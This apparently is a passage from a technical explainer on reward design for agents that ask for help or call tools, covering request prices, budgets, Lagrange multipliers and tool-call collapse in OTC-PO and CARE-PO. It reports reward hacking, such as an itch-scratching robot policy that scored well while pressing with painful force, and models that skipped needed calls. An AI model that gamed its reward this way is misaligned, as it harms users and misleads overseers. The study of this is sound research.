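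The designer might also have learned what made medium jobs difficult by reading the agent's questions about them. Without those questions, someone has to find the failures by checking jobs on which the agent didn't ask. At a price of 0.5, one in four of these jobs fails, so a random sample of 20 has a 0.3% chance of containing no failure. At 0.2, one in ten fails, and that chance rises to 12%. These figures assume that the checker can recognise a failure. Pan and colleagues point out that in applications such as traffic control or epidemic response, designers may see the true reward only occasionally or not at all.

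Another way to detect reward hacking is to compare the agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tried this on two traffic tasks with misweighted rewards. Their simplest detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 81% of the time on the first task and 89% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. These rates come from only 10 policies on the first task and 12 on the second, and every detector they tried did poorly on at least one kind of flawed reward.

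Setting the price too low can be a worse error than setting it too high. If an agent can ask for help at each of a hundred steps and each request burdens the helper by 0.2, a price near zero could lead to a total burden of up to 20 for a success worth 1, though a burden that large would be hard to overlook.

### Whether the designer's mistake counts as hacking

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that terms such as "reward hacking" unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed objective. They are right about the blame, since the designer set the wrong penalty.

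The definition used here concerns outcomes, not intent. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise defines reward hacking by the effect of optimisation on the true objective, and calls a reward misspecified if it does not preserve the designer's order of preference. The agent behaves the same way whether the designer misjudged the helper's time, forgot the harm of failure or chose the price carelessly.

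A wrong price does no harm in a fully trained agent if the error is too small to change the best policy. When the error does cause reward hacking, someone has to examine the price to find the problem. Monitoring the agent for deception would find nothing wrong, because the agent hides nothing.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that helps correct the error. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interprets it in light of the training environment, and acts cautiously in new situations. It would not rely only on a penalty chosen for harmless practice jobs to decide how often to ask when failures could hurt someone.

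### Checking a price by asking what it treats as equal

Knox and colleagues suggest testing a reward function by finding the gambles it treats as equal to a certain outcome. Take a bad outcome A, a certain outcome B and a good outcome C. The indifference point is the probability p at which

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

where G here is the total reward for each outcome. The designer then compares p with the risk that people would actually accept.

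*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example with a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of success is 50/60, or five successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car covers more than 55 kilometres per crash, so the reward is less cautious than the numbers 10 and −50 make it look.

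Knox and colleagues applied the test to nine published reward functions for autonomous driving. Seven ranked a drive that ended in a crash above leaving the car parked. The other two passed that simpler check, but none of the nine required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

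Knox and colleagues say designers can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent learns. Starting small addresses the concern that a realistic penalty would teach a poor driver to stay parked and never improve, but leaving the penalty low changes the task.

An agent that can ask for help can fail alone, succeed with help or succeed alone. The recorded rewards are 0, 1 − c and 1, where c is the price of a request, so the agent does equally well by asking or working alone when its chance of succeeding alone is 1 − c. At a price of 0.5, it works alone whenever that chance is above 50%. With the omitted harm included, the true values are −4, 0.8 and 1, and the threshold is 4.8/5 = 96%. The designer can also ask how many requests it would be worth answering to prevent one failure. A price of 0.5 implies two and a price of 0.2 implies five, but the true values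 imply 25.

People may find this question easier than choosing a coefficient, and their answers can account for harm that the reward function omits. But someone who doesn't know about the harm can't account for it, and a helper and a customer may give different answers.

Designers rarely work this way. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their driving rewards by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found little guidance on how to balance the different goals of driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can't eat when thirsty. They had only four numbers to set, yet 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't match the task.

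Booth and colleagues found that the experts typically judged how good each situation was in isolation, whereas the agent maximises a sum over the whole run. It is easy to make the same mistake with a per-action cost, by judging the penalty for a single call and overlooking the total on tasks that need many calls. The researchers also found that 68% of the experts had fitted their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm or its settings. A penalty that produced good behaviour in one training set-up may therefore fail in another.

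Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 method scores a reward by how well it reproduces a person's ranking of outcomes. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. For the four agents in the table above, ranked by true value, the score is 1 at a price of 0.04, 0.67 at 0.2, −0.33 at 0.5 and −1 at 1. At a price of 0.2, the only reversed pair is the two best agents, so training favours the second-best agent despite the high score.

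In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. With such small groups and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

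Language models can now do much of this adjusting, but they need something to adjust towards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, then revises it based on how the trained agent behaves. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly changed the coefficients. One resulting policy, for a robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

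## A fixed price or a limit on use

A designer who can't put a price on a request may still know how many requests the helper can answer. If an agent handles 1,000 jobs a day and its helpers have time for 500 questions, the designer can allow half a request per job on average and leave the price to the training algorithm. The agent's problem is then to

maximise G subject to N ≤ d

where d is the limit, or budget. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines it as a decision problem with several reward functions. The agent maximises the total of one of them, while the totals of the others must reach set thresholds.

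In the running example with d = 0.5, the agent should use its requests where they add most. It asks on every hard job, which takes an average of a third of a request per job, and on half of the medium jobs, which takes the remaining sixth. It then completes 90% of jobs.

A limit avoids one of the errors that a price can cause, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. When every failure did harm of 4 that the reward omitted, the right price fell from 0.2 to 0.04. The best policy within a limit of half a request per job stays the same, since the omitted harm makes help five times as valuable on every kind of job. But if only failures on easy jobs do the extra harm, the agent still uses its spare requests on medium jobs when it should use them on easy ones.

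### How a multiplier finds the price

Most training methods maximise a single reward and can't impose a limit directly. The usual solution is to charge a price λ for each request and adjust it during training. This adjustable price is the Lagrange multiplier. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the agent on G − λN at the current price.
2. Measure N, the average number of requests in recent runs.
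3. Change the price to λ + η(N − d), or to zero if that is negative.

The step size η (eta) controls how fast the price moves. The price rises when the agent asks more often than the limit allows, which makes N − d positive, and falls when it asks less often. The price ends at zero if the agent stays within the limit even when requests are free.

The table follows the running example with d = 0.5 and η = 0.18, assuming the agent finds the best policy for each price before the price changes again.

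| Round | Price λ | Agent asks on | Requests per job | Change in price |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | All jobs | 1 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | All jobs | 1 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 0.18 | Medium and hard jobs | 0.667 | +0.03 |
| 10 | 0.39 | Medium and hard jobs | 0.667 | +0.03 |
| 11 | 0.42 | Hard jobs | 0.333 | −0.03 |
| 12 | 0.39 | Medium and hard jobs | 0.667 | +0.03 |

From round 10 the price moves back and forth across 0.4, the break-even price for medium jobs. The agent averages half a request per job over each pair of rounds, but never in a single round.

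The price of 0.4 is also the number of successes gained for each extra request the limit allows. Raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 would add 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 successes per job. If the burden of a request on the helper is equivalent to only 0.2 successes, the limit is too tight, and the designer should raise it to two thirds of a request per job. Beyond that, extra requests would go to easy jobs, where they add only 0.1 successes each.

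### When a price and a limit give the same policy

Suppose a policy is the best one at price λ and makes exactly d requests on average. For any other policy, with return G′ and request count N′,

G′ − λN′ ≤ G − λd

and therefore G′ ≤ G − λ(d − N′). If the other policy also respects the limit, then N′ ≤ d, so its return can't exceed G. A designer who finds a price at which the best policy uses exactly the allowed number of requests has therefore solved the constrained problem. In the running example with a limit of two thirds, any price between 0.1 and 0.4 will do.

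Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, for a broad class of problems under suitable conditions, the best achievable value is also the same in both formulations. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls it a fallacy to conclude that a designer only needs to find the right multiplier and then solve an ordinary problem with a fixed price, because several policies may tie at that price and most of them may break the limit or waste part of it.

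The tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors, has such a tie. Suppose the agent may listen 3.5 times per round on average. No price makes 3.5 listens the only best choice. At prices just below 1.75 per listen, the best rule is to wait for a lead of three, which takes 4.24 listens on average and breaks the limit. At prices just above 1.75, the best rule is to wait for a lead of two, which takes 2.68 listens and lowers the door's expected reward from 9.40 to 6.68.

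The agent can meet the limit exactly by mixing the two rules. If it waits for a lead of three in about 52% of rounds and a lead of two in the rest, it listens 3.5 times on average and earns 8.11. At a price of 1.75 this mixture ties with both pure rules, so the inequality above shows that no policy within the limit does better. But every other mixture of the two rules has the same expected recorded reward at that price, so the agent has no reason to choose 52% over any other share.

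The agent can also listen again with probability 0.57 each time the lead reaches two, which gives the same averages as choosing a rule at the start of each round. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, in a broad class of finite problems, an agent with K limits on long-run averages never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards. With one limit on requests, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

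Some designers will dislike even that, because a decision made by chance is hard to explain to the person it affects. A rule that treats the two doors differently comes close without randomness. If the agent waits for a lead of three when the sounds favour the left door but only two when they favour the right, it listens 3.44 times on average and earns 8.00.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which fixed weights do much worse. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer rooms and otherwise as much time as possible in a middle room, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Suppose the middle room earns 1 per step and the designer chooses a reward for each outer room. If both rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the middle room as often as it can, and nothing makes it divide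 the rest of its time evenly between the outer rooms. If either reward is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the outer room with the higher reward. If both equal 1, every policy ties. Yet the agent can solve the problem simply by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step.

These examples bear on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

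A price and a limit on requests often differ little in practice. They differ most when the agent faces only a few distinct kinds of situation. In the earlier example, where success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of 1 − d produces exactly d requests per job, without the agent having to choose at random.

### Stopping the training

The ties cause trouble when the designer chooses a policy to deploy. In the table, an agent from round 10 exceeds the limit by a third, and an agent from round 11 leaves a third of it unused. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that a designer can't in general stop at some round and assume the latest policy is close to the best one.

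Their solution is to keep adjusting the price after deployment. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every price in a range, with the price as an extra input. After deployment, the price rises and falls with the agent's recent behaviour, and the agent switches policies accordingly. The price thus records how far the agent has strayed from the limit. Under their assumptions, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, and the return falls short of the best possible by at most a small margin that shrinks with the step size.

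In the three-room simulation, the agent spent either too much or too little time in an outer room during each short period, but averaged one third overall. A larger version required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements over 200,000 steps.

Averaging the policies from many rounds also works in principle, but with neural networks it could mean storing every version. A third approach is to change the price quickly and the policy slowly. In the running example, the share of medium jobs on which the agent asks could drift towards one half instead of jumping between none and all. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* tests this in a simulation with one state and two actions. The policy settled on the right mixture. When the policy changed quickly and the price slowly, the policy kept swinging between extremes. The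 post gives no complete proof, and convergence was slow even in that tiny example.

### Clarifying questions under a budget

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) tested a budget on a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes programs. Each programming problem had an ambiguous, contradictory or cut-off description. The model could ask clarifying questions before submitting its program, and a second language model with the full description played the user. The score was the average share of hidden tests that the program passed.

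The researchers trained ten models on 303 problems, under seven budgets ranging from 0 to 2 questions per problem. Each of the 80 rounds covered 32 problems. After each round, the multiplier changed by 0.1 times the difference between the average number of questions and the budget, but always stayed between 0 and 10. If the model asked 0.2 questions too many on average, the multiplier rose by 0.02. Each question counted separately, so the model couldn't lower its count by putting several questions in one message.

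The table gives results on 417 test problems for the untrained model and the three budgets with two training runs each.

| Training budget | Questions per problem | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 0.856 | 0.690 |
| 0.5, two runs | about 0.45 | 0.683 and 0.719 |
| 0.75, first run | 0.782 | 0.761 |
| 0.75, second run | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| 1.0, first run | 0.859 | 0.778 |
| 1.0, second run | 1.072 | 0.764 |

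With a budget of 0.75, both runs scored 5.8 to 7.1 percentage points higher than the untrained model while asking fewer questions. With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as before and scored about the same. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, it scored lower than the untrained model, and budgets above 1 brought no further gain.

The budget explains less of the improvement than it appears to from the table. Above a budget of 1, the multiplier stayed near zero, so those models trained almost as if questions carried no penalty, and they still beat the untrained model. Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that ordinary training contributed to the gains in score, while the budget controlled the number of questions. Part of the improvement must come from better programming, because on problems where both the trained and untrained models asked exactly one question, those trained with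 a budget of 0.75 scored 7.1 points higher. In two of the three sample dialogues they print, the untrained model submitted a bare value or formula instead of a complete function and scored zero, a mistake that a model could correct without learning anything about when to ask.

The differences between budgets are also uncertain. The two runs at a budget of 0.5 differed by 3.6 points, more than the gap between the best runs at 0.75 and 1.0. The 417 test problems are variants of at most 100 original ones, so significance tests that treat them as independent probably overstate the certainty. Every problem was defective, so the study can't show whether the models would avoid asking questions when nothing was missing. The simulated user always gave the same answer to the same question, whereas a real person might hedge or misunderstand.

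Rajput and Vogelstein did not train models with a fixed price, so they don't show that a budget gives better results than a well-chosen price at the same number of questions. The budget saved them from searching for a price that would produce each number of questions, but they still trained a separate model for each budget. Their multiplier isn't a break-even price either, because they rescaled success and question counts before combining them.

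### What an average limit leaves open

A limit on the average number of requests per job lets the agent decide which jobs go without help. Suppose 90% of jobs need one request, which adds 0.3 to the chance of success, and the other 10% need five requests, which add 0.9 in total, or only 0.18 per request. If the limit is half a request per job, the agent uses all its requests on ordinary jobs and none on the difficult ones, where it may be nearly certain to fail without help. This is the best policy if all failures matter equally. If failures on the difficult jobs are also the most harmful, the agent meets the limit and maximises G but serves the designer badly.

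The programming models didn't show this pattern. Under budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, they asked more questions on problems with several defects than on problems with one. But each question could resolve at most one defect, and no failure was worse than any other, so the experiment didn't create the conditions in which not asking would be most dangerous.

A designer can instead set a limit for each run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that tracks how much of the allowance is left and sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds it. This protects a helper from getting fifty questions in one run, but an agent that has used its last request must continue alone, however badly it needs help.

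Many limits also act only during training. Rajput and Vogelstein's models had no question counter or multiplier during testing. The model trained with a budget of 0.25 questions per problem met it on the 52 problems used to select a version, but asked 0.417 per problem on the test set. One of the two models with a budget of 1.0 also exceeded it significantly. The model with a budget of 0 never stopped asking questions within its 80 rounds. If users bring vaguer problems, models may ask even more questions, though the designer may want that.

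Keeping the multiplier active after deployment controls how often the agent asks, but it can stop the agent from asking when it needs help. In the running example, if the price starts at 0.39 and only hard jobs arrive, the agent asks on all of them and the price rises by 0.09 each round. After five rounds the price reaches 0.84 and the agent stops asking, although it fails 80% of these jobs alone. From then on, it asks in roughly every other round. With a fixed price of 0.2, it would have asked on every job.

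The choice between a price and a limit should therefore depend on what is scarce. If each request takes a few minutes of someone's time and more people can be called in, a price lets requests rise and fall with need. If one person can answer only 20 questions a day, a limit fits better. A designer who picks the limit d without knowing what requests are worth can make the same mistake as one who picks the wrong price. The best available check is the final multiplier, if it is in the same units as G.

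### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

A designer who sets a fixed penalty for each request assumes that enough saved requests can make up for a failure. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and a request would prevent any fatal error, which the designer scores at −1,000. The agent works alone whenever the risk of a fatal error is below one in 5,000. If every step carries a risk of one in 10,000, the agent never asks, and over 10,000 steps it makes a fatal error with probability 63%. Never asking is correct if −1,000 is the real loss, because the penalties for asking at every step would total 2,000. If nothing could make up for the error, no finite score describes it, and under any positive request penalty the agent will repeatedly accept a small enough risk. A limit on average use has a similar flaw, since it can force the agent to take some risks without asking.

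The break-even rule also needs an estimate of what help would add, and an agent may have no safe way to get one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. The agent can't safely try both, because a wrong choice is permanent. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

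Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. They treat reward and the number of requests as separate objectives, rather than charging for requests or fixing a budget in advance, and note that it's unclear how to choose a trade-off between the two. The agent must come close to the mentor's average reward per step, while the share of steps on which it asks must approach zero as the run gets longer. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but follows a separate path, so an agent that enters Hell keeps falling behind a mentor who reached Heaven. Some earlier definitions measured only how well the agent acted after its mistake.

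The method has four steps:

1. The agent predicts the mentor's action from what it has learned so far.
2. It looks for a similar state in which it once asked for help because the state was unfamiliar, and in which the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If no such state is close enough, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, though it still asks occasionally at random to improve its predictions.

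Each request about an unfamiliar state makes nearby states familiar for that action, so these requests become rarer as the agent covers the states it is likely to meet. A wrong prediction in a familiar state does limited damage because the mentor took the same action in a similar state. The method requires closer matches for longer planned runs. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, then approaches zero as the planned run gets longer, even though more steps could go wrong.

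This result depends on strong assumptions. A mentor must be available at every step. The agent's performance is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's, so the agent may be careless if the mentor is. The agent must observe the whole state and know a sufficiently simple set of policies that includes the mentor's. An action that is safe in one state must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

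The agent must also measure similarity correctly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and no existing method can do that. In the CoinRun experiment described earlier, a method that looked for unusual observations did only about as well as asking at random.

The rate of asking can also fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each state and the run has T steps, the upper bound on the share of steps with a request shrinks roughly as T raised to the power −1/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for n = 1 is 10% for a run of 10,000 steps and 1% for 100 million. For n = 10, it is still 43% at 100 million steps and doesn't reach 10% until 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

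## How success and cost are combined, and why training can end with no calls

Every reward so far has subtracted a penalty for calls from the value of success. If s is the outcome of one attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure), m is the number of calls in it, and c is the penalty per call, the reward is s − cm. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, a success with 12 calls scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while an agent that gives up without making any calls scores 0.

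That order is right if twelve calls cost more than a success is worth. But many designers penalize calls only to discourage waste, and would accept twelve calls for a correct answer. Several recent methods for training language models therefore multiply the success by a factor instead of subtracting a cost.

### Subtracting a cost or multiplying by a factor

The reward is s × f(m), where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and m is the number of calls. The efficiency factor f(m) equals 1 when there are no calls and shrinks as calls increase, but stays above zero. If each call multiplies the reward by 0.9, a success with 12 calls scores 0.28. Every failure scores 0, so every success scores higher than every failure. But a failure after 20 calls scores the same as a failure after none, so the reward gives the agent no reason to make fewer calls on attempts that fail.

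The two rewards also have different break-even prices. Suppose a request raises the chance of success from p to q and multiplies the reward for a success by 1 − c. Asking is then worthwhile when q(1 − c) > p, which rearranges to

q − p > qc

Under multiplication, the agent loses c only when it succeeds, so its expected penalty is qc. In the running example, help always works, so q = 1 and both rewards give the same rule. They differ most on nearly hopeless jobs. In the earlier example, where help raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, the break-even penalty is 0.05 under subtraction but 0.5 under multiplication.

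The choice between multiplication and subtraction matters if the helper's time is a real expense. At c = 0.2, multiplication gives 0.08 for asking and 0.05 for working alone, so the agent asks. But if the request takes helper time worth 0.2 of a success, the true value of asking is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, which is worse than working alone. Subtraction is therefore better when the expense is real, though multiplication is better suited to discouraging waste.

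### OTC-PO

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, proposed a multiplicative reward called OTC-PO for language models that use a search engine or run code. In their main experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores the efficiency factor. One version of the factor depends only on the number of calls:

f(m) = cos(πm / (2m + L))

Wang and colleagues set the constant L to the maximum number of calls allowed. With L = 4, the factor is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two, 0.59 for three and 0.50 for four.

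The other version works with GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts each question several times and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the others. Let n be the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far. If n is above zero, the factor simplifies to

f(m) = sin(πm / (m + n))

With n = 2, a correct answer scores 1 with two calls, 0.87 with four and 0.59 with eight. If n = 0, the cosine formula applies.

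Wang and colleagues also tried adding the factor to the correctness score. They report in a footnote, without figures, that the model then raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. This can happen with the cosine factor even though, under addition, every correct answer scores more than 1 and every wrong answer scores at most 1. Training maximises the average reward, and four calls lower the factor by 0.5, so making them raises the average only if they increase the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

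Multiplication can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time alone and 90% of the time with one call. With L = 4, calling earns 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.78 on average, less than the 0.80 it earns alone, so the best policy is not to call. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward preserves accuracy, but their argument is about an ideal model that answers every question correctly.

OTC-PO's results varied with model size and training algorithm. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model trained with the first version cut its searches from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, and its accuracy barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. A 3B model cut its searches from 1.74 to 1.01, but its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. With the GRPO version, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 44.4%. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC-PO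 as cutting redundant calls without sacrificing correctness, which overstates how well the first version worked at 3B.

Wang and colleagues also measure "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. Their best 7B model scored 0.448 on Natural Questions. A 7B model trained without search answered 27% of the same questions correctly. If such a model made one search per hundred questions, its productivity would be 27, about sixty times higher. The measure therefore favours a model that almost never uses its tools, even if it answers far fewer questions correctly.

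### CARE-PO's rule for failures

*CARE-PO*, the method described earlier that counts repeated calls twice, also multiplies two terms. The first is the value of the result. It is 1 for a success, and for a failure it is b times the share of the required evidence that the attempt found. The second is an efficiency factor:

U = 1 + λ tanh(γ(1 − u))

Here u is the cost of the attempt, λ (lambda) limits how far the factor U can move from 1, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly U changes. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, U lies between 1 − λ and 1 + λ. The method calculates u by dividing the charged calls by a reference budget for the task, then adding the share of the required evidence that the attempt did not find.

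A failed attempt can earn at most b(1 + λ), by finding all the evidence very cheaply. A successful attempt earns at least 1 − λ, however many calls it makes. A failure therefore never outscores a success if

b < (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, b must be below 1/3 for every success to score higher than every failure. The researchers set b no higher than 0.30, so a failure earns at most 0.45 and a success at least 0.5. Subtracting a penalty for each call can give the same guarantee if the designer limits the number of calls. With at most 20 calls, any penalty below 0.05 per call keeps every success above zero.

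The evidence term does more to keep useful calls worthwhile. An attempt with no calls finds no evidence, so u = 1 and U = 1. An attempt that finds all the evidence within the budget has a U of at least 1, so calls within the budget are worthwhile whenever they raise the chance of success. Without the evidence term, a correct answer with no calls would have u = 0 and, with γ = 1, a U of 1.38. Ignoring partial credit for failures, using the whole budget would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 38% in relative terms.

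That partial credit also restores some reason to save calls on failed attempts, because a failure that found some evidence scores higher if it used fewer calls. This may matter a good deal, since in one test of a 9B model, more than half of the calls that CARE-PO saved came from attempts that would otherwise have used all 20 allowed calls, and nearly all of those attempts failed.

### When stopping is a mistake

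Making no calls can be the best policy, as it was at a price of 1 in the earlier price sweep. In a collapse to no calls, by contrast, the agent stops calling even though calls would raise its recorded reward.

A low call count alone doesn't mean that tool use has collapsed. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) trained a 7B model to solve math problems with or without running code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model averaged 0.02 calls per problem with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 0.83 calls and 91.0% accuracy for a model trained on correctness alone. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems, it still averaged 1.45 calls. It had cut its calls most sharply on problems it could usually solve without them.

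Other cases are less clear. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model trained to use image-processing tools went from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, and interprets the drop as efficiency. The average doesn't show whether the model kept the calls it needed. Forcing some extra calls, as described earlier, would help settle this.

### How training gets stuck

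An agent that can't yet use a tool well is penalized for its calls but gains little from them. Suppose a skilled search would raise the agent's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, but an early search raises it only to 0.22. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, each early search lowers the expected reward by 0.08. Multiplying by 0.87 instead of subtracting the penalty still lowers the reward, since 0.22 × 0.87 = 0.19, which is less than 0.2. The agent therefore learns to stop searching before it learns to search well, just as the speakers in the maze experiment cut back on messages before their listeners could interpret them.

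GRPO can also make a tiny penalty affect training as much as a large one. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all eight attempts, but in one of them it makes a call that lowers the reward from 1 to 0.99. That attempt's score is about −2.6. If it had given the only wrong answer in the group and earned 0, its score would also have been about −2.6. The division cancels the size of the penalty, so training discourages a correct answer with one extra call as strongly as a wrong answer. Fang and Sun call this "sign reversal" because a correct attempt gets a negative score.

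In OTC-PO's GRPO version, n is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at a question. The researchers keep the lowest value found across rounds of training, so n can fall but never rise, which adds to the pressure to make fewer calls. If guessing is right one time in twenty, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight attempts without calls is correct, and one correct guess sets n to zero for that question. With L = 4, the reward for a correct answer with two calls then drops from 1, when n was 2, to 0.71. With L = 20, it drops only to 0.97, but the comparison within the group can magnify even that gap.

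When every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, they all receive the same penalty, so comparing them provides no information about the penalty. If that number is zero, no attempt shows what reward a call would have earned. The model can still learn which answers are correct, but nothing in the group teaches it to make calls, so it may never start again even if the designer lowers the penalty.

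### A collapse in a larger model

The CARE-PO paper compares its method with OTC-PO on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models could search the web, fetch pages, run Python and read files. They were trained on 300 tasks, each of which required looking up at least two pieces of evidence.

At 27B, OTC-PO's calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300 of 500. In a second, 1,000-step run, the model again stopped calling, and its success rate in training fell too. CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per attempt in the longer run. Neither method collapsed at 9B or 4B.

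The CARE-PO researchers don't compare OTC-PO's recorded reward with and without calls, but the reward formula suggests this was a genuine collapse. If they set L to their limit of 20 calls, as Wang and colleagues did with theirs, a correct answer with five calls would still earn 0.87 when n was zero. Never calling would earn more than making five calls only if it kept at least 87% of the successes, which is unlikely on tasks the researchers chose because they require evidence.

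The evidence against OTC-PO itself is weaker because it comes from the developers of a competing method, who reimplemented OTC-PO from its paper. Fang and Sun note that the official code isn't public. Wang and colleagues tested models only up to 7B and reported that OTC-PO substantially delayed the early collapse often seen with GRPO. Model size may not explain the difference, because the learning rate was also higher at 27B than at the two smaller sizes.

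The next table shows results on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of long tasks for AI assistants. CARE-PO trains a single model to respond to a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt, and penalizes calls more heavily under the low tag. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model | Training | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4B | None added | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| 4B | OTC-PO | 28.1% | 4.14 |
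| 4B | CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| 4B | CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9B | None added | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9B | OTC-PO | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| 9B | CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9B | CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27B | None added | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| 27B | OTC-PO, before the collapse | 52.1% | 5.57 |
| 27B | CARE-PO, low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27B | CARE-PO, high effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

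CARE-PO reduced calls at every size, and success rose in five of the six comparisons with the original models. OTC-PO also greatly reduced calls without lowering success, though its 27B result comes from a version the researchers saved before the collapse.

CARE-PO did worse on four other sets of questions, most of which need only two lookups. At 9B, both effort settings lowered success on all four sets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, success fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort, compared with 70.6% for OTC-PO. The low-effort model made only 23% as many calls as the original, so it probably skipped some that it needed. Even on GAIA, a separate language model judged that 21% of the calls saved at low effort had been necessary. At 27B, neither setting changed success significantly on these sets, and at 4B, neither lowered it significantly.

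Ending training with no calls is the extreme case of making too few. A model can keep making calls throughout training, as the 9B model did, and still make too few on new questions.

### Fixed budgets, missing evidence and injected successes

CARE-PO replaces OTC-PO's moving target with a reference budget fixed throughout training. Before training, a language model reduces a successful attempt at each task to its essential steps and counts them. A second check is meant to catch budgets that are too low. The budgets range from three to five calls. By the end of training, successful attempts by the 27B model averaged 2.57, 3.51 and 3.54 calls on tasks with budgets of three, four and five, so the model had learned to make more calls on tasks that needed them.

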